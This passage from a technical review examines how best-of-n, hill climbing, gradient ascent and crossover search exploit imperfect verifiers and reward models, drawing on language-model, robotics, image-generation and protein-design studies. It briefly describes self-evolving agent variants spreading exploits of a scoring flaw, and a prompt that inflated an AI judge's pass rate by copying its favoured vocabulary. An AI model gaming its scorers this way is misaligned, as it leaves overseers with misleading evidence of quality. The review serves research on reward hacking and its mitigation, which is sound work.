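A KL budget much larger than log(*pM*) therefore does not improve the bound and risks overoptimization. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of about log *n*, so the number of samples worth drawing should grow roughly as a power of the number of relevant comparisons.

The verifiers in the experiment had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the gold model. Aouad and colleagues trained each verifier on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any *n* up to 8,192. A straight line in √log *M* explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and 95% to 96% when a third of the training labels contradicted the gold model's preference. The proof assumes normally distributed rewards, but the line fit well even though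 the actual gold scores were somewhat skewed.

The same formula fitted a second method, tilting, about as well. Tilting gives every answer in the pool a weight that grows exponentially with its verifier score, then averages the gold scores with those weights. In theory, RL with a KL penalty aims for this weighted distribution. But the experiment only reweighted the same 8,192 answers, so the similar fit is weak evidence about real RL training or about a search that edits and recombines answers.

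These fits also test only the formula's dependence on *M*, because each one uses the best *n* for a given verifier. Support for the dependence on *K* comes from the theory and the older results. For the smallest verifiers, a straight line in log *M* fitted just as well as one in √log *M*. Either way, labels have strongly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%.

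### When more samples make the result worse

In ordinary use, many verifiers never show the fall in true reward that follows the rise in the textbook pattern. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, using public pools of 32 answers per prompt from four generators. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was no worse than the average answer. All six exceptions were in Python programming. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at two samples and fell 5.9 percentage points by 32. For three other models, accuracy was higher with no selection. Selection lowered it by 7.6 points with Nemotron-340B and by about 17 points with each of the much smaller Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B.

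On two sets of maths problems, the same researchers drew 256 answers per problem and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, the true reward showed no statistically supported fall with any of them. This is consistent with the 2021 maths experiment, where the peak came at 400 samples, more than were drawn here.

Results from robotics are mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Every few steps, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. The verifier predicted the outcome of each and scored it for progress and safety, and the arm carried out the highest-scoring one. The verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors, rather than a learned model. The errors were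 either noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, drawing more samples still helped. The arm completed its task safely in 43.8% of attempts with one sample and 47.0% with 75, and safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, 75 samples gave 49.8% safe completion and 4.5% violations. Sampling with the imperfect verifiers therefore achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion and a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

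Results did get worse on some groups of tasks. In one set of obstacle-avoidance tasks with position noise, going from 30 samples to 75 raised the verifier's average score from 0.182 to 0.202, while the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. Safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50. Khattar and colleagues picked out such groups after seeing the results, so these cases show that a decline can happen but not how common it is. A count across 40 of the tasks gives firmer evidence. Between 5 and 75 samples, the number of times the arm made a dangerous movement that the verifier had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 with the weak-arm error and from 16 to 42 with the strong-arm error.

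In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested learned verifiers on simulated robots. They trained small networks on comparisons of recorded movements and used them to choose among noisy copies of an action. With 500 comparisons, selecting among 16 or more copies did clearly worse than taking one copy at random (530 points against 755 on a task where a robot arm opens a drawer). With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the random copy at every number of samples they tried.

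### How to compare algorithms fairly

Best-of-n has one setting, *n*, while other search algorithms have settings such as the number of rounds, population size, branching number or number of rollouts. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as the same amount of search before they can compare which algorithm exploits a verifier most.

| Scale | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
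| Compute | Cost of generating and scoring all candidates | Algorithms select with different strictness at the same cost |
| Verifier calls | Number of scores the search requests | One step and one whole answer both count as a call |
| KL divergence | How far the selected answers have moved from the generator's | Includes changes that affect neither score, and often has no formula |
| Verifier score reached | How far the search has raised the quantity it maximizes | Comparable only for the same verifier and the same prompts |
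| Distance from training data | How unfamiliar the selected answers are to the verifier | No standard measure, and unfamiliar answers can still get accurate scores |

Compute and verifier calls are the easiest to record and matter most to a developer with a fixed budget, but they are poor measures of optimization pressure. In the same robot study, Bakshi and Bose compared their usual planner, which draws one batch of noisy plans and averages them with weights based on their scores, with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws new plans close to the best ones so far. With a perfect verifier, the cross-entropy method was the strongest optimizer they tried. With a learned verifier, it exploited the verifier more than any other optimizer did on the arm tasks. On a task where the arm slides a plate, it scored about 70 points and never succeeded, while the usual planner scored 436 and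 succeeded in 15 of 20 runs. Its performance still collapsed when the two methods had the same budget. This could mean that the cross-entropy method finds worse plans at any given verifier score, or only that it reaches higher verifier scores with the same budget, and a comparison at equal budgets can't distinguish the two.

KL divergence works well for comparing methods that only choose among, or reweight, the same candidates. Bakshi and Bose ran their planner with two weighting rules at many settings. Within each task, the true return fell close to one curve in √KL, with the same form as the best-of-n curve from 2022. Any rule that returns one of *n* independent samples stays within log *n* nats of the generator, because it can't return an answer outside those samples.

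For hill climbing and crossover there is no such limit and no simple formula. Calculating the KL divergence requires the probability that the whole search ends at a particular answer, which means adding up the probabilities of every sequence of edits or pairings that could lead there. It also requires the probability that the generator would write that answer unaided. That probability may be tiny for an answer spliced together from two others, and if it is zero, the KL divergence is infinite. The KL divergence is easier to bound for step-by-step search, because the divergences of successive choices add up. If a search chooses the best of ten versions at each of three steps, the divergence is at most 1.40 nats per step, or 4.21 nats in total.

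Knowing the exact KL divergence would not be enough to tell which method is more vulnerable. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) proves an upper limit on the gap between verifier score and true reward that depends on distance, but also gives a counterexample showing that the method that can move furthest is not always the most vulnerable. A short move can reach answers that the verifier scores wrongly, even when a longer one would reach answers it scores accurately. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

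Bakshi and Bose found that distance from the verifier's training data does not predict exploitation by itself, though it seems closer to the cause. On a window-opening task, most of the situations the robot met were unlike the training data even without search, and search still improved the results. Similarity to the training data does not guarantee reliable scores either. Their 500-label drawer verifier ranked 88% of held-out training pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true return.

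The verifier score reached is the most useful common scale for comparing search algorithms, because every one is designed to raise it and anyone can record it. The earlier worked example with three-part answers shows what we can learn by comparing algorithms at the same score.

| | Best-of-10, whole answers | Best of 10 for each part | Best-of-158, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated, in whole answers | 10 | 10 | 158 |
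| Verifier calls | 10 | 30 | 158 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 1.40 | 4.21 | 4.07 |
| Verifier score | 2.18 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| True quality | 1.09 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

In this example, choosing part by part optimizes the verifier score more per word than best-of-n does, but the two algorithms exploit the verifier in the same way. For the same amount of text, choosing part by part inflates the score by 1.88, against 1.09 for best-of-10. When best-of-n draws 158 whole answers, enough to reach the same verifier score, its true quality and inflation are also exactly the same.

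The opposite error is also possible, because an algorithm that looks safer at equal compute may only have optimized less, like a hill climber that gets stuck early. It will have a small gap between verifier score and true reward, but so would best-of-n with a smaller *n*. Researchers should therefore compare true reward at equal verifier score as well as at equal compute. Any difference that remains at equal score comes from the kind of candidates that the algorithm finds.

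In Gao and colleagues' RL experiments, the apparent effect of a KL penalty depended on whether runs were compared at equal KL divergence or equal verifier score. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the verifier score but left the gold score, their measure of true reward, unchanged. When runs were compared at equal verifier score, those with the penalty had a lower gold score, so more of their verifier score was error. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

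To compare algorithms at equal verifier score, the same verifier has to score the finished answers of every algorithm, even if a tree search used step scores along the way. Equal averages can also be misleading, because one algorithm may have moderate scores on every prompt and another very high scores on a few. If the search uses an adjusted score, as pessimistic selection does when it lowers the scores of uncertain candidates, the comparison should use the original score.

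The harder problem is that the algorithms may not reach the same scores. In the worked example, best-of-n would need more than a million samples to reach an average verifier score of 7. A search that builds on its own earlier results might reach that score in a few hundred verifier calls, and we could then compare it only with an extrapolation of the best-of-n curve.

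## Does hill climbing exploit a verifier more than best-of-n does?

Hill climbing can exploit a verifier far more than best-of-n, because it can reach candidates that the generator would almost never produce. Whether it does depends on what it edits and how far it goes.

In this made-up example, candidates differ in a single number, *x*. The true reward is *x* − *x*²/4, which rises until *x* = 2 and then falls. The verifier learned from candidates near zero, where the squared term hardly matters, so its score is *x*. The generator draws *x* from a standard normal distribution. Best-of-n keeps the largest of *n* draws, while hill climbing starts at zero and moves by 0.5 in whichever direction raises the score.

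| Search | Verifier score (*x*) | True reward at that *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.54 | 0.95 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.51 | 0.94 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-1,000,000 | 4.86 | −1.04 |
| 5 uphill steps | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| 10 uphill steps | 5.00 | −1.25 |
| 20 uphill steps | 10.00 | −15.00 |

For best-of-n, the table uses the winner's average *x*. Twenty uphill steps take about 40 verifier calls if the program tries both directions each time, and they end at a true reward of −15. Best-of-n would need about 10²³ draws to get there. The verifier has the same error in both cases, but best-of-n can only choose from what the generator produces, while the hill climber has no such limit.

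In this example, the two algorithms do equally well at equal verifier score. Five uphill steps and best-of-100 both end near *x* = 2.5, because each candidate is a single number and the score determines which one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n also did roughly equally well at equal verifier score. But when a candidate consists of thousands of numbers, many candidates share a score, and hill climbing may find worse ones. Suppose the verifier badly overrates a region that contains one in a billion of the generator's candidates. Best-of-100 will almost certainly miss it, but a hill climber can follow rising scores into it.

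### Gradient ascent on frozen surrogates

Engineers face this problem in the off-line case, where they search against a frozen surrogate model and can't measure new designs. If the surrogate is a neural network and a design is a list of numbers, they can use gradient ascent. This is a form of hill climbing that calculates the direction in which the score rises fastest, so it doesn't have to try out neighbouring designs. Each step is

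$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta \nabla \hat{f}(x_k)$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the surrogate and η sets the step size.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) explains why gradient ascent on a learned surrogate often fails. In many problems, the valid designs form a thin sheet in a high-dimensional space, and all the training data lie on that sheet. Away from it, the surrogate's predictions are too high in some places and too low in others. Gradient ascent moves toward the places where they are too high, and it may end at a design that performs badly or isn't valid.

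Their remedy changes the surrogate and leaves the search almost as it was. During training, the program repeats these steps:

1. Take a design from the training data.
2. Run 50 steps of gradient ascent from it on the current surrogate.
3. Adjust the surrogate to lower its prediction at the end point and raise its predictions for real designs, while still fitting the measured values.

In symbols, training minimizes

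$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E_{D}\big[(\hat{f}(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(E_{\mu}[\hat{f}(x)] - E_{D}[\hat{f}(x)]\big)$$

where *D* is the training data, *y* is a design's measured value and μ is the distribution of the end points. The first term is the ordinary fitting error. The second grows when the surrogate predicts higher values at the end points than for real designs. If α is too small, the overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data at all. Trabucco and colleagues therefore set a limit on the gap between the two averages and let the program adjust α to meet it.

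The final search starts from the best recorded design and also takes 50 steps, so it should stay in the region where training lowered the predictions. The researchers proved that the average prediction at the search's end points is no higher than the average true value there, given a large enough α and several assumptions about the network and the true function.

They tested the method on seven tasks, including designing robot bodies, superconducting materials and DNA sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs per task, and the researchers evaluated all of them. The best design for each task had an average normalized score of 0.985 with the conservative surrogate, against 0.750 with plain gradient ascent. Gradient ascent on the average prediction of several surrogates came second, with 0.852.

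However, picking the best of 128 designs takes 128 true evaluations, which can hide a large number of bad designs. The median design shows better what a search produces when nobody can check the results. These are the medians for six of the tasks:

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
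| Hopper robot controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| DNA for ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain gradient ascent usually turned good designs into much worse ones. Its best Hopper controller scored 1.035, slightly above the best recorded controller, but its median scored 0.092. The conservative surrogate avoided most of this damage, though on three of the six tasks its median design was still worse than the best recorded design.

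Plain ascent had the better median on two tasks, protein binding and superconductors. A design in the protein-binding task is a string of eight DNA letters, and there are only 65,536 such strings, so a search has little room to reach invalid designs. The "true" values in the superconductor task came from another learned model, so that result is weaker evidence that the designs were good.

Trabucco and colleagues also tracked true performance step by step. Plain ascent could find good designs if stopped at the right step, but the designs soon got worse after that. An engineer without true evaluations can't tell when to stop. The conservative surrogate was much less sensitive to the number of steps. It is one of several pessimistic methods, which deliberately lower the scores of candidates that the verifier may overrate. The experiment shows how badly unconstrained hill climbing can go wrong,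 but it doesn't measure how much worse it is than best-of-n, which wasn't among the methods compared.

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) later confirmed the problem in the laboratory. In *Beyond the training set*, they redesigned part of the protein shell of a virus used in gene therapy. One surrogate predicted whether a shell would assemble around its genetic material, and another predicted how well the virus would deliver that material to cells. Starting from nine sequences, they ran 15 rounds of AdaLead, a genetic algorithm that they describe as a local search. They then measured about 5,000 sequences from all the rounds, including those that an engineer would normally discard.

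Predicted delivery rose over the rounds, but so did the surrogate's error, even though the surrogate had been accurate on held-out sequences similar to its training data. The assembly surrogate had predicted that every selected sequence would assemble, but most of those from the late rounds did not. Like a hill climber, AdaLead builds each round's candidates from the previous top-scoring sequences, though it is not a pure hill climber.

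A search can keep finding better designs even as the surrogate's error grows. Damani and colleagues also ran AdaLead for up to 50 rounds in a simulation to design a short protein that folds into a given shape. The surrogate became worse at ranking the designs as the search went on, but their simulated scores kept improving.

### Searching over an image generator's noise

Experiments with image generators seem to point the other way. Ma and colleagues argue that local search reduces "verifier hacking", because it changes a candidate only slightly each time. They compared three ways to search over the noise that a diffusion model turns into a picture. Random search is best-of-n. Zero-order search is the hill-climbing procedure from the first section. Search over paths works on half-finished pictures:

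1. Draw *N* noise patterns and partly denoise each one.
2. Make *M* copies of each half-finished picture and add different fresh noise to each copy.
3. Remove slightly more noise than step 2 added, predict what each finished picture will look like, and score the predictions.
4. Keep the *N* highest-scoring pictures and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they are finished, then return the best.

This is closer to beam search than to hill climbing, since it scores and discards unfinished candidates.

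The evidence that local search helps comes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The generator made pictures of given classes, such as huskies or volcanoes, and the verifier was an image classifier. Ma and colleagues measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated pictures with those of real ones. Poor pictures and a lack of variety both raise FID, so lower is better. As random search considered more candidates, FID eventually got worse, although another measure, based on how confidently a separate classifier recognizes the pictures, kept improving. Zero-order search and search over paths reduced this problem. When zero-order search took larger steps, its FID also began to get worse as the search continued.

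But FID got worse mainly because the pictures lost variety, as Ma and colleagues conclude. As random search continued, individual pictures became more realistic, but the set covered less of the range of real photographs. The verifier scores one picture at a time, so it can't reward a picture for being different from the others. If it gives the highest scores to typical huskies, a stricter search returns more typical huskies. That is a failure only if the user wants a varied collection rather than one good picture of a husky. In the engineering design failures, by contrast, the selected candidates were themselves bad.

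Ma and colleagues also compared the algorithms on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied text prompts, with one final picture per prompt. Each search had the same computing budget, enough to generate 96 pictures. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had no part in the search, served as an outside grader and rated the selected pictures on five aspects, including visual quality and accuracy to the prompt. Each cell in this table gives the verifier score followed by the outside grade. Without search, the outside grade was 84.29.

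| Verifier (score without search) | Random search | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score (5.79) | 6.38 / 86.04 | 6.33 / 85.90 | 6.31 / 85.86 |
| CLIPScore (0.71) | 0.82 / 86.15 | 0.81 / 85.48 | 0.81 / 85.45 |
| ImageReward (0.97) | 1.58 / 87.09 | 1.50 / 86.22 | 1.49 / 86.33 |
| Ensemble of all three | – / 88.18 | – / 87.25 | – / 86.84 |

Random search, which is best-of-n, had the highest verifier score and the highest outside grade with every verifier. At this budget, it optimized the verifier more than the local searches did, and that extra optimization improved the pictures.

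The table shows no sign that the local searches found better pictures at a given verifier score. With ImageReward, a verifier trained on human preferences, random search raised the outside grade by 4.6 points per unit of verifier score, compared with 3.6 for zero-order search and 3.9 for search over paths. With Aesthetic Score, which predicts how people rate a picture's appearance, all three raised it by about 3.0 points per unit. These ratios are only a rough substitute for a comparison at equal verifier score. The differences are small, the table has no error margins, and the outside grader is a learned model that may share some of the verifiers' preferences.

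The effects on other measures were mixed. When the verifier was CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, random search lowered Aesthetic Score from 5.79 to 5.68, and the local searches lowered it slightly less, to 5.72 and 5.71. When the verifier was Aesthetic Score, the local searches slightly lowered ImageReward and random search slightly raised it.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With random search, switching from Aesthetic Score to the ensemble raised the outside grade by 2.14 points, while the largest difference between algorithms when using the ensemble was 1.34 points. Best-of-n also exploited an unsuitable verifier on a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, which tests whether pictures match their prompts. Selecting by Aesthetic Score, which ignores the prompt, lowered the score for correct textures from 0.629 to 0.583, whereas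 selecting by ImageReward raised it to 0.736.

*Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli, 2025) makes a similar comparison on infrared street scenes, with each search limited to 12 generated images. Random search raised the verifier score from 0.119 to 0.601 and improved FID from 74.6 to 66.7. Zero-order search reached a verifier score of only 0.421 and an FID of 69.2. Random search therefore did better on both measures, including the one that had favoured local search on ImageNet. However, 12 candidates may be too few for the loss of variety to show.

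### What holds a hill climber back

The engineering and image results differ partly because the searches edit different things. Gradient ascent on a surrogate changes the design itself, so nothing keeps the design valid. Zero-order search changes the noise that the generator turns into a picture. As long as that noise looks like an ordinary random draw, the generator could have produced the same picture without the search. Ma and colleagues make this point about their method, which leaves the generator unchanged and selects from the range of pictures the generator has learned to produce.

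Zero-order search is also a weak optimizer in a space with many dimensions, because most random changes barely affect the score. If the noise consists of 10,000 numbers and the score is almost linear over one step, the better of two random steps raises the score, on average, by only 0.56% as much as a gradient step of the same length. On DrawBench, zero-order search tried two neighbours per round, which allowed about 48 such steps within its budget, so its lower verifier scores are unsurprising.

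A gradient doesn't always give such a large advantage in practice. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues found that gradient ascent on the noise improved faster at first but was not clearly better than zero-order search as the computing budget grew. They rescaled the noise after every gradient step to keep its overall size normal.

Without some constraint of this kind, a search can leave the generator's distribution even though every candidate passes through the generator. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small diffusion model that generates points on a ring. In one test, 100 steps of gradient ascent on the noise moved the points towards high-reward areas. In another, 1,000 steps moved every point out of the generator's distribution, because the noise had drifted into regions that a random draw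 would almost never reach. The paper also proved that if the score varies smoothly with the noise, small enough steps never lower the average score, so one can't rely on a falling score to detect that the search has left the distribution.

With full-sized image models, 50 steps can be enough to exploit the verifier. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Tang and colleagues' method to raise the Aesthetic Score of Stable Diffusion's picture of a fly. The result scored high but no longer showed a fly. When the reward was darkness, the method produced almost completely black pictures and lost the white cat described in the prompt. Both failures occurred even though the method penalizes improbable noise.

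Zhai and colleagues note that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture, so limiting how far the noise moves doesn't guarantee that the picture stays similar. They instead penalize changes in the distribution of pictures, using an approximation to the KL divergence. Their pictures had lower average Aesthetic Scores than those of the older method, but people preferred them in 80.3% of comparisons. Zhai and colleagues also describe best-of-n as less hackable than gradient ascent on noise. That fits the reasoning here, but they didn't measure the difference because they tested only methods that optimize noise.

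Newer methods still carry this risk. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) warns that gradient ascent on a single reward model can produce pictures with visual defects or the wrong content. Its own search combines several reward models, limits the number of steps and caps the size of the gradient. Engineers similarly use a trust region to limit how far a search can move before they check the surrogate again.

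Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search*, give a mathematical account of what plain gradient ascent leaves out. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the generator's distribution and *f* a positive verifier score. A reasonable goal is to sample pictures with probability proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub> · *f*, which favours pictures that are both plausible and highly rated. If ρ is the distribution of pictures that the search currently produces, its KL divergence from that goal is

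$$E_{\rho}[-\log f] + \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, p_0) + \text{constant}$$

Gradient ascent on the verifier lowers only the first term and doesn't account for the second, which measures how far the pictures have moved from the generator's own. Zhang and colleagues' search also adds a little noise after each step and uses the generator to remove it, which pulls the picture back towards what the generator would normally make.

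The same study also tested whether best-of-n selection can correct errors introduced by hill climbing. Gradient ascent on one classifier steered the generator towards a given class, and the program then picked the best of several results. When the same classifier guided the ascent and picked from eight candidates, a separate classifier recognized the right class in 35.8% of the selected pictures. This rose to 49.2% when a second classifier picked from the eight, and was 37.5% when it picked from only four. The test covered only two classes, but the result makes sense, because a classifier that overrates a picture during the climb will still overrate it in the final selection.

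Repeated edits can work better than best-of-n if the search takes the generator's own probabilities into account. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) applies Markov chain Monte Carlo to language models. These methods repeatedly propose a change to the current answer and accept or reject it by a random rule, so they sometimes accept a lower score. After many rounds, this rule produces answers that follow a chosen distribution. Faria and Smith choose one that favours high verifier scores but stays close to what the generator would write, much like the tilted distribution in the previous section.

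On grade-school maths problems, with a reward model trained for the task, Faria and Smith's sampler consistently beat both best-of-n and majority voting. Running the sampler for longer only brings it closer to its chosen distribution, so extra computing time doesn't keep adding optimization pressure. By contrast, hill climbing keeps pushing the score up, and best-of-n selects more strictly with every extra candidate.

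## Does combining candidates by crossover spread the verifier's errors or dilute them?

Crossover can spread the verifier's errors or dilute them, depending on what the verifier gets wrong. If it overrates particular parts of answers, crossover can collect several of those parts in one child. If it overrates only certain combinations of parts, crossover tends to break them up. Experiments don't show which effect is larger, because most of them change several things at once or use a checker that makes no mistakes. Crossover made little difference in the clearest test of its own effect.

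### An example with two halves

As an illustration, suppose an answer has two halves, and its true reward and verifier score are each summed over the halves. A sound half has a true reward of 1 and a score of 1. A flawed half has a true reward of 0, but the verifier gives it a score of 1.5. Each of the two parents has one flawed half, and the flaws are in different halves.

| Answer | First half | Second half | Verifier score | True reward |
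|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | Flawed | Sound | 2.5 | 1 |
| Parent B | Sound | Flawed | 2.5 | 1 |
| Child with A's first half and B's second | Flawed | Flawed | 3 | 0 |
| Child with B's first half and A's second | Sound | Sound | 2 | 2 |

Crossover produces two children, the best possible answer and the worst, and a search that selects by score keeps the worst. The best child scores lower than both parents. Selection causes the damage, since crossover only rearranges the parents' halves. The children have the same total score and the same total true reward as their parents, but they are further apart on both, so selection has a larger effect.

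Best-of-n can find the same bad answer, but is less likely to. Suppose the generator has an independent 1% chance of making a flaw in each half of an answer. Only one answer in 10,000 has both flaws, so a sample of 100 contains such an answer about 1% of the time. But 40% of the time, the sample contains at least one flawed first half and at least one flawed second half, and a single crossover can join the two flawed halves.

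People usually argue for crossover with the same arithmetic, because crossover also brings together rare good parts. It spreads an overrated part only if that part scores higher than the sound alternative. If the verifier gave a flawed half 0.5 instead of 1.5, that score would still be too high, but the search would keep the perfect child.

### When the error belongs to a combination

Now suppose the verifier overscores an answer only when it contains two matching flaws, such as an invented theorem in the first half and a confident appeal to it in the second. Together the flaws score 3 but have a true reward of 0, and either one alone scores 0. If the program crosses this answer with a sound one, each child gets one sound half and one flawed half. Each child scores 1, which equals its true reward, so neither inherits the inflated score.

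But the overrated parent still has the highest score, so a search that keeps its best candidate will return it. Crossover therefore removes the error only if children replace their parents. Crossover also can't break up the pair once most of the population has it, because both parents then pass on the same two halves.

Crossover can also create new errors by joining halves that are inconsistent with each other. One half of a maths solution might use *x* for a price and the other for a quantity. Such mismatches are rare in the generator's ordinary answers, so a verifier trained on those answers may not have learned to penalize them.

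Xu and colleagues worked out how unusual spliced answers are. Let *V* be the first half of one answer and *U*′ the second half of another, independent answer. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the generator would write a given text. If *H* is the average surprisal of ordinary answers, then

$$E[-\log P(V,U')] - H = I(V;U) + \mathrm{KL}(P_V P_U \,\|\, P_{V,U})$$

Here *I*(*V*;*U*) is the mutual information between the two halves of an ordinary answer, which measures how much knowing one half reduces uncertainty about the other. The KL term is never negative, so splicing raises the average surprisal by at least the mutual information. Splices are therefore more surprising when the second half of an answer normally depends more on the first.

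They then tested this on 4,000 answers that a small Llama model gave to maths problems. They counted how often a new candidate had a higher surprisal per token than 90% of ordinary answers. The share was 10.2% when the model continued an opening, and 33.0% when the program spliced in a segment from another answer. Letting the model rewrite the text around the borrowed segment reduced the share only to 27.3%. A learned verifier has probably seen few such texts in training, but the test didn't measure whether its errors were larger on them.

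### Population diversity

A genetic search can also concentrate on one error because an overrated candidate becomes a parent too often. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how variants that exploit a flaw in the scoring pass the exploit to their descendants until the whole population uses it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can start this process. Its program, Vesper, uses a separate AI agent to inspect each candidate and prevents those suspected of cheating from becoming parents.

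How fast an error spreads depends on the rule for choosing parents. Many programs choose a candidate with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. Suppose 99 candidates score 2 and one overrated candidate scores 3. The overrated one gets 2.7% of parent slots at a temperature of 1, but 60% at a temperature of 0.2. If it scored 5, its share at a temperature of 1 would rise to 17%.

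Tournament selection is less sensitive to extreme scores. The program draws a few candidates at random and makes the highest-scoring one a parent. With tournaments of five, the top candidate in a population of 100 gets 5% of the parent slots, however inflated its score is. That is still five times the average share, so its descendants can eventually take over the population.

Diversity delays this takeover and makes two parents more likely to differ, so that crossover can break up a bad combination. But it also gives crossover more kinds of flaws to combine. In the two-halves example, the worst child needed parents with different flaws. Diversity also doesn't help with the final choice if the program still returns the highest-scoring candidate.

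*Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection* (Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues, 2021) used a genetic algorithm to choose which columns of a dataset to give a classifier. The surrogates were classifiers trained on 6% to 50% of the data. To enforce diversity, the algorithm lets two parents mate only if they differ in enough places. It uses no mutation, and when progress stalls, it rebuilds the population around its best member.

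Across 14 datasets, searching with the surrogates was about one percentage point less accurate than running the same genetic algorithm with all the data. Keeping the population at 40 instead of halving it at each stage raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.16). Neither the mating rule nor the larger population removed the loss, though some of it may come from imprecise surrogates rather than false optima.

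Another way to preserve diversity is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. Bhattacharya describes a design in which many islands use inaccurate models that need little compute and pass candidates to a few islands with accurate models. The islands with inaccurate models can have false optima that score higher than anything on the accurate islands. Separate populations therefore help little if the program compares scores from different models without rescoring the candidates.

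### AdaLead and its test bench

AdaLead is the genetic algorithm that Damani and colleagues used in the virus-shell experiment. Sinai, Slocum and colleagues (2020), in *AdaLead*, introduced it together with FLEXS, a set of simulated design problems for comparing search algorithms. Each round goes as follows:

1. Measure the true value of a batch of sequences and update the surrogate.
2. Keep as seeds all sequences in the batch with a true value within 5% of the best.
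3. Recombine the seeds, with a 20% chance of crossing over at each position.
4. Mutate each result repeatedly until the surrogate predicts that it has become worse than its starting point.
5. When the budget of surrogate queries runs out, send the candidates with the highest predictions for measurement.

In the main tests, each algorithm could measure 1,000 sequences and make 20 surrogate queries per measurement. AdaLead chooses its seeds by measured value, so an overrated sequence loses its advantage once measured. A deployed language model usually has no comparable measurement to correct the verifier's errors.

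To control the quality of the surrogate, Sinai and colleagues mixed the true value with noise:

$$\phi'_\alpha = \alpha^d \phi + (1 - \alpha^d)\,\epsilon$$

Here φ is the true value, *d* is the distance to the nearest measured sequence, and ε is random noise drawn from an exponential distribution that depends on that neighbour's true value. The setting α ranges from 0, where the surrogate's predictions for new sequences are pure noise, to 1, where the surrogate is perfect. In between, its predictions get worse as *d* grows. If α is 0.9, the true value has a weight of 90% one step away, 59% five steps away and 12% twenty steps away.

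The algorithms compared with AdaLead included DyNA-PPO, which trains a sequence generator by reinforcement learning, and CMA-ES, which samples from a distribution and keeps shifting it towards good results. DbAS and CbAS repeatedly retrain a generative model on high-scoring sequences, and CbAS also gives less weight to sequences that are unlikely under its original model. For each algorithm, the table shows the average number of peaks found whose true value exceeded 75% of the maximum. A peak is a sequence that is better than all its immediate neighbours. The learned surrogate was a group of three neural networks.

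| Problem and surrogate | AdaLead | DyNA-PPO | CMA-ES | CbAS/DbAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, perfect | 31.3 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 2.6 |
| DNA, learned | 11.7 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| DNA, uninformative | 5.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| RNA, perfect | 12.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| RNA, learned | 3.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| RNA, uninformative | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

AdaLead found the most peaks in every row, even with a useless surrogate, where it still searches by trial and error because it keeps changing the best measured sequences. But much of its lead comes from being a better search to begin with. On the DNA problems, AdaLead found 63% fewer peaks with the learned surrogate than with the perfect one. The drop was 62% for CMA-ES and 82% for DyNA-PPO.

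Recombination explains little of AdaLead's success. Sinai and colleagues tested the algorithm with and without recombination, using both a perfect surrogate and a learned one. Recombination slightly improved the best sequence and the number of different peaks found. Nearly all of the benefit came at recombination rates below 0.3, and higher rates tended to hurt when the surrogate was noisier.

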